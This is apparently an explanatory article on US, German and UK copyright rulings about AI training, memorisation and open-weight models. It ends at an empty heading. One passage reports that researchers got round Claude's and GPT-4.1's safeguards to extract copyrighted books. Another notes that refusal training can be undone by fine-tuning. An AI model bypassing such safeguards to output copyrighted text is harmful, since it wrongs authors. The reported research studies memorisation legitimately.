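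The Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on the first factor is Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol based a series of portraits on one of her pictures. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Court held that the first factor favoured her. Warhol had changed the picture's look and arguably its meaning, but both works were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation charged for its version.

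The Court judged only that licence, not Warhol's other uses of the photograph. The Motion Picture Association told the U.S. Copyright Office that a non-commercial purpose can therefore become commercial when someone uses the work differently. If courts apply this to models, a university that publishes its weights for research and later sells a writing service based on them can't assume that the first use will protect the second.

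Warhol also made the first factor more of a balance, in which courts must weigh how far the use has a new purpose against other considerations, including whether it is commercial. The law firm MSK notes that some commentators thought this made commerciality the main question. The Second Circuit in Hachette and the Third Circuit in UpCodes didn't read it that way, and Hachette still called transformativeness "central". The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* criticizes the Third Circuit for giving transformativeness more weight than commerciality.

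Restrepo quotes an earlier Supreme Court case, Google v. Oracle, for the rule that non-commercial use weighs in favour of fair use, but commercial use doesn't necessarily weigh against it. Newspapers and publishers, for example, sell criticism and reporting, and much of it is fair use.

If a court finds that a developer copied books for a sufficiently different purpose, giving the model away may therefore add little to its defense. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Alsup still found its training fair. If the purpose is much too similar, perhaps because the developer trained a model specifically to write romance novels, the developer is in roughly the same position as the Internet Archive, whose use was non-commercial but still not fair. Free release should matter most between these cases, when the model does some of what the books do and a good deal that they don't. Even then, a judge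 who counts free release in the developer's favor may also consider how many readers will pay for a book when the model is free.

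## How US courts have weighed market harm, and what experiments show

The fourth fair-use factor concerns the copyright owner's losses rather than the copier's commercial gain. Authors say AI training costs them money in several ways. A model may reproduce so much of a book that people read the output instead of buying a copy. A developer that trains without permission pays no licence fee. People can also use the model to write new books that copy nothing from the author's but compete for the same readers, a harm lawyers call market dilution.

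A developer that gives its model away earns less from the authors' books, but it may also reach more people who want to use the model to write competing books. The main training cases so far haven't required a judge to weigh one effect against the other.

### Anthropic's closed model

Claude is a closed model, so free release played no part in Bartz v. Anthropic. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen in 2021 and at least two million from another pirate library in 2022, knowing they were pirated. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

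Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use. He also found the scanning of purchased books fair, because Anthropic only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones and didn't pass any on. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies (judge's summary, reproduced in Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*).

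Alsup rejected both of the authors' main claims of market harm. He dismissed market dilution with his comparison to schoolchildren, and he said the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market in training licences. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users to prevent this, and Alsup likened them to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book anyone could see. He said the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing text.

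A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on that part of the ruling as easily, because users can remove any filter it supplies. Keeping Claude closed therefore helped Anthropic on the fourth factor, and would have helped just as much if Claude had been free of charge.

Anthropic still risked enormous damages over its pirated library. Its $1.5 billion settlement covers roughly half a million works. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to withdraw Claude. Publishing Claude's weights would not have been a defence, because the claim concerned how Anthropic obtained and kept the books.

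### Meta's downloadable model

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the same court considered a model that anyone could download. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training Llama on their books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks AI copyright cases, Meta decided to train on LibGen in the spring of 2023, after employees took the question of licensing to Mark Zuckerberg.

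Releasing its model for free didn't help Meta on the question of whether its use was commercial. Judge Chhabria noted that Meta expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Because Meta expected revenue on this scale, its free release was commercial in a way that a university's might not be.

However, he also found the use highly transformative, and said the authors would therefore need to win decisively on market harm. He quickly rejected their argument that Llama harmed the market by reproducing their books, because it would output no more than about 50 words of any of them, even in response to prompts designed to extract the text. He also quickly rejected their argument that the missing licence fees were a loss. He thought this was circular, because Meta owed those fees only if it needed permission, which was the question he had to decide.

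He took market dilution much more seriously than Alsup had. If someone buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person, he reasoned, the first has replaced the second even if it copies nothing. No other use, he wrote, "has anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works". Authors who want to prove this kind of harm would need evidence on four questions:

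1. Can the model write books that could replace the authors', either now or in the near future?
2. Where do the authors' books sell, and do AI-written books compete there?
3. How many sales does the competition cost, and will the loss grow as models improve?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers weren't allowed to copy the books?

The last question may be the hardest, because a model never trained on the plaintiffs' novels might still write passable romances. In that case, copying those novels would have caused little of the market harm.

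The thirteen authors had no such evidence. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes Chhabria as saying that they "never so much as mentioned" market dilution when they sued. Meta had offered an expert analysis that found no sign that Llama had reduced the authors' sales. Chhabria concluded that on this record the fourth factor "can only favor Meta", a passage reproduced in Sookman (2025), *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*. His ruling covers only these plaintiffs, and he predicted that authors with better evidence would often win.

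According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he also accepted that Llama would probably help people create new expression, and counted this public benefit in Meta's favour. But he rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training data would harm the public. On this reasoning, a developer of a free model can cite the benefits to its users, but those benefits don't show that it should get the books without paying.

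Chhabria's dilution argument depends on what a model can write and how fast, so it would apply to a hosted model as well as to Llama. It isn't settled law, and even the Copyright Office, which accepts the theory, calls it "uncharted territory". Chhabria postponed ruling on the authors' separate claim that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them. As with Anthropic's library, the price of the finished model has no obvious bearing on that claim.

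### A competitor that wrote nothing

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training concerned a search engine for lawyers that didn't generate text. The engine was built by a start-up, Ross Intelligence. A user typed a question in ordinary English, and the engine returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy.

According to Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the Third Circuit in September 2026, Ross needed examples to train the engine. It hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The question writers used thousands of headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law in court opinions, from Thomson Reuters's legal research service, Westlaw. Ross sold its engine at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won some law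 firms over.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left fair use to a jury, then in 2025 decided the question himself and ruled against Ross. He found harm to Westlaw's own market and to a potential market for training data. The Third Circuit upheld the result for 2,243 headnotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a consultant's account of the opinion, reports that the court found the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross argued that it had used a tiny part of a collection of 28 million headnotes and that its engine would widen public access to the law, but it lost. The court pointed out that Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves and had used the headnotes because they were easier.

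If Ross had given the engine away, its use would have looked less commercial. But the engine would still have done the same job as Westlaw, and law firms that switched when the prices were similar would have had a stronger reason to switch to a free one.

The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other parties to test its reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The reasoning poses the greatest risk to a developer that trains on one publisher's material to compete with that publisher. A general-purpose model competes less directly with any one author's book than Ross's engine did with Westlaw, though a model tuned to write thrillers would be a closer competitor.

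### A free service that will probably win

Five months earlier, the same appeals court had sided with UpCodes, which gives away complete copies of ASTM's technical standards. Judge Restrepo, who wrote that opinion, also sat on the panel that ruled against Ross.

The court thought the likely harm to ASTM's sales from UpCodes's free copies of whole standards was limited. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, notes that the court called the fourth factor, market harm, "equivocal" and found that the other three favoured UpCodes. *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information*, from the research library association ARL, adds that the court rejected a comparison with the Internet Archive's free lending because the Archive had served the same purpose as the publishers, while UpCodes was telling people what the law required of them.

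In a brief filed in May, while its own case was still pending, Thomson Reuters (2026) had to distinguish that case from this ruling. It described UpCodes as a minimally commercial use with a different purpose and little evidence of market harm, and said that Ross had copied legal analysis to create a competing product. The distinction is fair, but it also means that courts don't assume a free service harms a market. They look at what people use it for, and an AI developer that gives its model away will have to show that most people don't use it as a cheaper source of novels.

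### The case about MPT and Books3

In re Mosaic LLM Litigation fits the question better than any of these cases, because the developer let everyone use its models on permissive terms. MosaicML, a start-up that Databricks bought in 2023, published the language model MPT-7B under the Apache 2.0 licence in May of that year. It also released MPT-7B-StoryWriter, a version designed to read and write long stories, under the same licence. MosaicML had trained this version further on fiction from Books3. Novelists including Stewart O'Nan and Rebecca Makkai sued. MosaicML admits downloading Books3 and the books portion of RedPajama, an open training dataset, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

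Both sides have asked Judge Charles Breyer to rule without a trial, and there is no trial date. The court has moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, by video only. He will also hear requests to exclude two witnesses and to accept briefs from outsiders.

One of those briefs, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), supports MosaicML and Databricks. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group. According to the brief, the novelists argue that training can't be fair unless the developer licensed or lawfully acquired every copy in its dataset, that AI-written fiction of any kind can compete with their novels, and that researchers who want books should license them.

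EFF and Chamber of Progress reply with an argument that concerns open datasets more than open weights. Non-profits and researchers have built large public collections from the web, and these inevitably include copyrighted material. The brief cites a finding that at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from one of these collections, Common Crawl. Like other critics of licensing, the two groups fear that a duty to prove lawful acquisition would favour the richest companies. They add that MosaicML hadn't compiled the collections it used.

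This is a good argument for protecting a developer who trains on billions of web pages, a few of which turn out to be pirated. It is much weaker for Books3, because a developer who downloads a collection of pirated books doesn't get infringing copies by accident.

On market dilution, EFF and Chamber of Progress argue in their brief that copyright protects authors against copies and close imitations but not against competition. The novelist Naomi Novik told Congress in 2014 that she learned her craft by writing fan fiction. She now sells fantasy novels, and a reader may well buy one instead of another author's book about dragons. Similarly, the two groups argue, if readers choose an AI-written romance over a Bridgerton novel, Julia Quinn may lose income but has no claim unless the new book copies protected parts of hers.

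The objection is strong, because authors have never owned a genre, but it doesn't fully answer Chhabria, who was asking about the effect of the developer's copying. Quinn couldn't sue over an independently written romance, because nobody would have copied her book to produce it, whereas MosaicML did copy books and has to justify doing so. The fourth factor concerns the effect of that use on the market for the works, and its wording doesn't say that the harm must come through a second copy.

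The brief also objects to blaming developers for what other people do with a general-purpose tool. It cites the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in Cox v. Sony, which held that a company doesn't infringe merely by offering the public a service it knows some people will misuse. The ruling should appeal to open developers, who don't run the model for their users. But Cox concerned a company's responsibility for its customers' infringement, while the novelists are suing MosaicML over its own copying.

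StoryWriter may be harder for MosaicML to defend than MPT-7B. MPT-7B is a general model with many uses unrelated to fiction, whereas MosaicML made StoryWriter for stories by training on novels. The Copyright Office says that further training usually narrows what a model does and may bring it closer to the purpose of the original works. Releasing StoryWriter for free doesn't change that purpose. But StoryWriter is a small model from 2023 and writes poor fiction by current standards, so the novelists may struggle to show that they lost many sales because of it.

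### The OpenAI cases in New York

OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's. The combined lawsuits by book authors and newspapers before Judge Stein mainly concern the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts. Stein has not yet ruled on the requests to decide fair use without a trial.

Stein's ruling could matter to open developers even though it concerns OpenAI, which sells access to its models. If OpenAI wins despite its revenue, an open developer will have less need to argue that its own model is free. If OpenAI loses because its models flood the market for books, free release will hardly help a developer whose model can do the same. Free release would help more if Stein ruled against OpenAI mainly because it makes money from its models.

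### Readers who compared people with models

Chhabria asked whether models can write books that replace those of human authors. The most direct evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which reports a preregistered experiment with two groups of readers.

The researchers chose 50 award-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of these authors, for $75 per passage. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

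In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They left the passages that the human writers had been imitating out of the training data, so the models couldn't just recite them.

The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. So did 516 college-educated readers whom the researchers recruited online. In all, the two groups made 10,920 judgments, some about which passage better matched the author's style and some about which was better written. The table shows how often they preferred the AI's passage:

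| Model | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Instructions only | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 80% | 70% |

The percentages for models with instructions only follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. (An odds ratio can make a result look bigger than it is. The 80% in the last row corresponds to a ratio of 16.65.)

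Trained writers disliked the ordinary models' prose, partly because of its clichés, but they changed their minds when the models were fine-tuned on an author's books. The fine-tuned models won on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, clearly for 21 of them. How much an author had published made little difference. A program for detecting AI text caught 97% of the ordinary models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. None of the fine-tuned models' passages repeated the authors' text word for word.

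Fine-tuning a model on an author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison understates the cost of using a model because it leaves out the work of turning raw text into a coherent book.

All the models in the results were closed. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, but dropped it because it followed long instructions badly. So the experiment doesn't directly measure how much an open model could harm authors. But open models have improved a great deal since then, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune them on an author's books.

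### What the experiment says about sales

The results are better evidence on Chhabria's first question than on his third. The readers compared short passages without paying for anything, and they didn't know that a machine had written half of them. Many people might choose differently in a bookshop if the books were labelled as machine-written. The human comparison was also imperfect, because the passages came from talented writers at the start of their careers imitating somebody else. The models' passages were never compared with Atwood's own.

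The general readers' preference probably extends beyond the sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and chose the AI's 54% of the time. The margin is narrow, but publishers would have reason to worry about a product that readers choose about half the time and that costs almost nothing to make.

Chhabria had guessed that famous authors would suffer least, because readers seek out their particular voices, and that the flood could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results count against his guess about famous authors, since the fine-tuned models imitated distinctive voices very well. But they may be underestimating how much a well-known name protects an author. Unknown novelists lack that protection, so Chhabria's worry about new authors seems sound.

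Sales data would be stronger evidence than any of this, but there is much less of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that AI-generated books have already become popular on Kindle and other self-publishing platforms. That popularity doesn't show whether other authors lost sales, because some of those readers may not have bought another book instead. Meta's analysis in Kadrey is evidence against lost sales, but it covered only a few authors, when people seldom used Llama to write novels.

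### The market for training licences

Evidence of a licensing market is easier to find, because publishers have signed deals, but judges disagree about whether harm to that market counts. Alsup and Chhabria said it doesn't, but Bibas disagreed. Thomson Reuters' own use of its headnotes to train an AI search tool gave his view some support. In the appeal of his ruling, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and several writers' groups argued that Ross was undermining an established market for training data.

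Chhabria's worry about circularity was more persuasive when hardly anyone sold licences for training. If a publisher has a price list and paying customers, a developer that takes the same books without paying may well have deprived it of a sale. The Copyright Office takes a similar view where licences are available or likely to become so. This reasoning doesn't help a novelist whose publisher has never offered her books for training.

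Free release could harm this licensing market in a way that a closed model wouldn't. A software company wanting a model that writes good English could license books and train its own, or it could download one whose developer used the same books without permission. Each company that downloads the model is a possible customer lost to publishers. Most of these companies would never have trained a model from scratch, so the number of lost sales is probably much smaller than the number of downloads. But a few large companies might have, and they would have been the publishers' best customers.

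### Does a free model displace more books?

The costs in the experiment suggest that price matters less here than in most markets, where economists would expect a free product to take more business from its competitors than an expensive one. Once a model was available, generating 100,000 words through a paid service cost $3. Someone who wanted to put a thousand novels on Kindle could generate the raw text for $3,000, far less than one human writer would charge for one manuscript. A free model would save them little, especially as they would still have to pay for computers to run it.

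Control over the model probably matters more than its price. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that developers could stop general-purpose models from imitating individual authors, or that courts could make fair use depend on telling readers when a machine wrote the text. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests for a novel in Atwood's style and close the account of someone who generates a thousand of them, but a developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

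But that control protects people only if the company uses it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the works of 30 living authors through OpenAI's own paid service. A hosted model that customers can fine-tune this way may harm those authors as much as an open one, and its owner also earns money from the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also divides the responsibility. If someone downloads an open model and trains it on all of Atwood's novels, that person has copied her books, and she can sue if she can find out who did it. The original developer may never have used her work. The experiment is strong evidence about what this second round of copying can do, but weaker evidence about the first round, in which a developer trains a general model on millions of books. Answering Chhabria's fourth question would require training otherwise similar models with and without those books and comparing the novels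 they write.

Courts are unlikely to accept an open developer's argument that its own model makes no difference because authors already face dozens of others that anyone can download. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, as the Second Circuit did when it ruled on the Internet Archive's lending, so a developer can't excuse the harm from its own model by pointing to the others.

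## Whether published weights contain copies of the works

Harm to an author's market depends on what people do with a model. Authors also claim that the weights themselves contain copies of their books, regardless of how anyone uses the model. If they are right, a developer that copied a novel for training also made a second copy in the weights, which lasts as long as the model does.

A company that publishes its weights gives any such copy to everyone who downloads them, while a company that only hosts its model keeps the copy on its own servers. This difference matters because American law gives authors control over distributing copies as well as making them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) consider what this could mean for Meta in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in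 May 2025, long after the rush at its release. If total downloads have reached a million, which the researchers think is a conservative figure, Meta may have distributed a million infringing copies of the first Harry Potter novel. Charging nothing for the model would not settle the matter, because giving copies away is still distribution.

The claim depends on how much of a particular book a particular model has retained, and anyone who has the weights can measure that.

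### Measuring memorisation

To test for memorisation, a researcher takes a passage of 100 tokens from a book and gives the model the first 50. She notes the probability the model assigns to the author's next token. She then supplies that token, notes the probability of the one after it, and carries on to the end of the passage. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives the chance that the model would continue the opening exactly as the author did:

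P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks quickly unless nearly every probability is close to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model assigns the same probability to each correct token:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of all 50 in a row | Average number of tries for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000000000009 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

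A model that gave each of the author's tokens a 50% probability would predict her prose very well, but it would almost never reproduce the passage. A high value of P is therefore good evidence that the model has retained those particular words. It doesn't prove that the model got them from the book, because people quote famous lines from novels all over the web.

The researcher can run the passage through the model once and read off all 50 probabilities without generating any text.

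### Fourteen models and two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues ran this test on 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3. They picked half the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by the authors who sued Meta in Kadrey. One of the researchers, Mark Lemley, co-wrote "Fair Learning" and has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if P was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. To reach that threshold, a model must assign the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. They then calculated how much of each book fell inside at least one extracted passage.

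To check whether a one-in-a-thousand chance was high enough to count as memorisation, the researchers also tested Llama on novels published in 2025, after Meta had trained it. For Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the probability of Llama reproducing any given passage was less than a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only widely repeated quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

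The results differed enormously from one model and book to another. The table shows how much of the text the researchers could extract at three stricter thresholds:

| Model | Book | P of at least 1% | P of at least 10% | P of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
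| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Most of the 200 books gave results much closer to his than to J. K. Rowling's. Even at the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised less than 2% of most of them, though more than 10% of many others. Its average on passages drawn at random from Books3 was about 0.6%, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Memorisation can therefore be rare overall even when a particular novel is in the weights.

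Before release, developers have some control over how much of a work a model retains. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B retained about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba retained about 4% and 6%. Among Meta's models, later generations typically retained more than earlier ones. Removing duplicate passages from the training data reduces memorisation.

These percentages describe short pieces of text. Extracting a whole book this way would require already having at least half of it to use as openings. So the researchers also tried to extract a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B starting with only its first few words. They recovered a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter novel, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case and doubt that people will use models this way, because there are easier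 ways to pirate a book.

For other books, the study probably underestimates what the weights hold. The researchers extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, but nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Cooper and some of the same colleagues have since found that they can often recover a passage near the 0.1% threshold almost word for word in a single try. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how much a current open-weight model such as Muse Spark Open has retained. Larger models in the study generally retained more.

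It is hard for authors to sue as a group because models memorise some books much more than others. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* but very little by most of his fellow plaintiffs in Kadrey. Members of an American class action have to share the same basic legal and factual issues, and the central fact here is how much of each book the model memorised.

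### Hosted models also retain books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four hosted models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers had to get round the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text.

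The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Ahmed and colleagues couldn't see the probabilities inside these models and instead counted long stretches of nearly verbatim output. But the results show that memorisation isn't limited to open-weight models, and that safeguards don't always stop models from outputting memorised text.

Anthropic can take an old model away from its users, but Meta can't do that with Llama 3.1 because its weights have been released. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results and waited 90 days before publishing. During that time, Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service. The researchers don't say that their warning was the reason, and their method still worked on some of the four systems when the 90 days ended.

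### When a retained passage counts as a copy

Whether a memorised passage makes the weights a copy in law is a separate question. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that memorised text must be somewhere in the model before it comes out, because a model "is not a magical portal". AI companies usually reply that weights contain only statistical correlations. This fairly describes what Llama learned from *Sandman Slim*, but it is an odd way to describe a file from which someone can recover all of *Harry Potter*.

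An MP3 file is also a set of numbers that is useless without software to play it, yet it can be a copy of a song. The comparison is imperfect because an MP3 holds one song, while a model's weights also do many other things. That difference seems a good reason not to call a model a copy of everything its developer trained it on, but a weak reason to ignore the few books it can reproduce.

Even if the weights are a copy, fair use may excuse it. Cooper and colleagues think the defence is strong when a company keeps the model inside a system that produces only non-infringing text, because the copy is then an intermediate step, like the scans behind Google's book search. When a developer sells or publishes the model, the model itself is the product, so precedents about intermediate copying apply less well. The law may treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, though the researchers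 see no good policy reason for this. They suggest that lawmakers may want to protect models from being declared unlawful copies, but perhaps not where the developer made choices known to increase memorisation, such as deliberately duplicating particular books.

### Rulings in California, Munich and London

Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that Judge Chhabria didn't analyse in Kadrey whether Llama's weights were copies. He considered memorisation only as a possible source of copied output. An American court may decide the question for the first time in an older case, which the artist Sarah Andersen and others brought against Stability AI and three other companies. Stability AI had published the weights of its image model, Stable Diffusion. The artists argue that the model is an infringing copy of their pictures and that distributing it amounts to distributing the pictures.

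In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found both theories plausible enough to proceed, according to NYU JIPEL, a law journal. Both depend on whether the model contains the artists' works in some form. He left that question for later, so the case has shown only that the claim is plausible. He also left open whether Stability would be liable for distributing copies itself or for inducing others to make them. That "depends on how Stable Diffusion works" and how others implement it, he wrote (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2024). The judge has moved the next hearing from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

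A court in Munich has gone much further. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" (Taylor Wessing's translation) in the models, and that it didn't matter exactly how memorisation works. Some of the evidence resembled the measurements on books. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the finding that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

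The same court applied this reasoning on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in the lyrics, title and style of songs such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno had produced recognisable versions of the tunes. They entered one prompt 176 times and chose the output that showed the copying most clearly, so the result looks easier to get than it was. But they needed only 12 tries for "Forever Young" and four for "Mambo No. 5", and none of the prompts described the melodies.

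In its Suno judgment, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that a model can contain a copy of a work even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, which everyone who downloads an open-weight model has. The court also held that Suno had communicated the songs to the public by offering its model and app, even if nobody asked for the songs. A developer of open weights could answer that it publishes a file rather than a service with a search box, and the court did say that a copy that is hard to extract may not count as publicly accessible. That argument would be weak if the model outputs a whole novel when given the novel's first few words.

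In both rulings the court also held that the European exception for text and data mining doesn't cover the copy left in the model, because that copy serves no further analysis. It accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare the training data. On this view, a developer could collect and analyse books lawfully and still infringe by publishing a model that had memorised some of them.

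Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook an accidental by-product of training for copying and undermined the exception. The worry is reasonable because no developer can promise that a large model has memorised nothing. But a songwriter whose lyrics the model reproduces intact has lost the same thing whether or not OpenAI meant to keep them. The court thought that developers should bear that risk because they choose how to train.

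The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion a week before the first Munich ruling, in a case brought by Getty Images, which licenses photographs, against Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of Stable Diffusion's weights. Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim, writing in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

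Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the facts. Stable Diffusion may have retained as little of Getty's photographs as Llama did of *Sandman Slim*, while ChatGPT plainly had retained the lyrics. But *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the British journalists' newsletter The Freelance, presents the Suno ruling as directly contradicting Getty, and it is hard to see how the Munich judges could accept Smith's description as true of models in general.

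Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 and was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty says an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, and that it is enough if making the weights would have infringed its copyright had Stability done it in Britain. Because this argument doesn't depend on memorisation, it should worry developers of open-weight models more than the Munich rulings do. A developer can reduce what its model memorises but can't change how it trained a model it has already published.

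### Why filters work differently for published weights

Developers try to prevent copied output by training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and by running separate software that checks the output and blocks passages it recognises. Only whoever hosts the model can make sure that this software stays switched on.

The training to refuse is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too, but users can undo it with further training. A developer that publishes weights could make keeping the filter a condition of its licence, but it would then have to find the people who removed it. Neither the MIT nor the Apache 2.0 licence contains such a condition.

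A filter also does not remove the copy in the weights. GEMA argued in its case against Suno that Suno's protective measures affected only the model's output. In the United States, a filter may still help a company's fair use defence, as it did in Bartz. Under the Munich ruling, even a perfect filter would leave OpenAI with infringing copies on any servers it uses in Germany.

### Whether the user should be liable instead

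Defenders of open release can argue that liability should fall on whoever produces the copy. A company that makes photocopiers isn't responsible for every page its customers copy, and on this view someone who downloads Llama and makes it recite a novel is the infringer. This rule is sensible when the user has to work hard to get the text. Cooper and colleagues agree that someone who needs hundreds or thousands of prompts looks like the person doing the copying and should bear some of the responsibility, but they think the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts are enough. The photocopier analogy fits that second case poorly, because a photocopier doesn't come with the book already stored in it.

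Even an unlikely output can occur many times when many people use a model. If a million people each entered the opening of a passage that the model had a 0.1% chance of completing word for word, about a thousand of them would get the rest of the passage, and most wouldn't know that someone else had written it.

The Munich court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that Suno had trained the models and was responsible for their design and what they memorised, so the models rather than the prompts largely determined the result. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court likewise suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

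Suno and Google both train their models and run them for the public. With an open-weight model, Meta might do the training while a cloud company runs the model and a student types the prompt. The Munich court's reasons apply better to Meta than to the cloud company, which had no influence over what the model memorised. But the cloud company is the one that can add a filter, so there is a good case for holding it responsible once an author tells it about the problem.

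The argument about users doesn't rebut the claim that the weights are themselves a copy. If they are, the developer made that copy before anyone typed a prompt, and each person who downloads the model makes another. Blaming whoever makes a copy would then mean blaming the developer first, and then the many people who downloaded the model without knowing that it contained a novel.

### What a court could order

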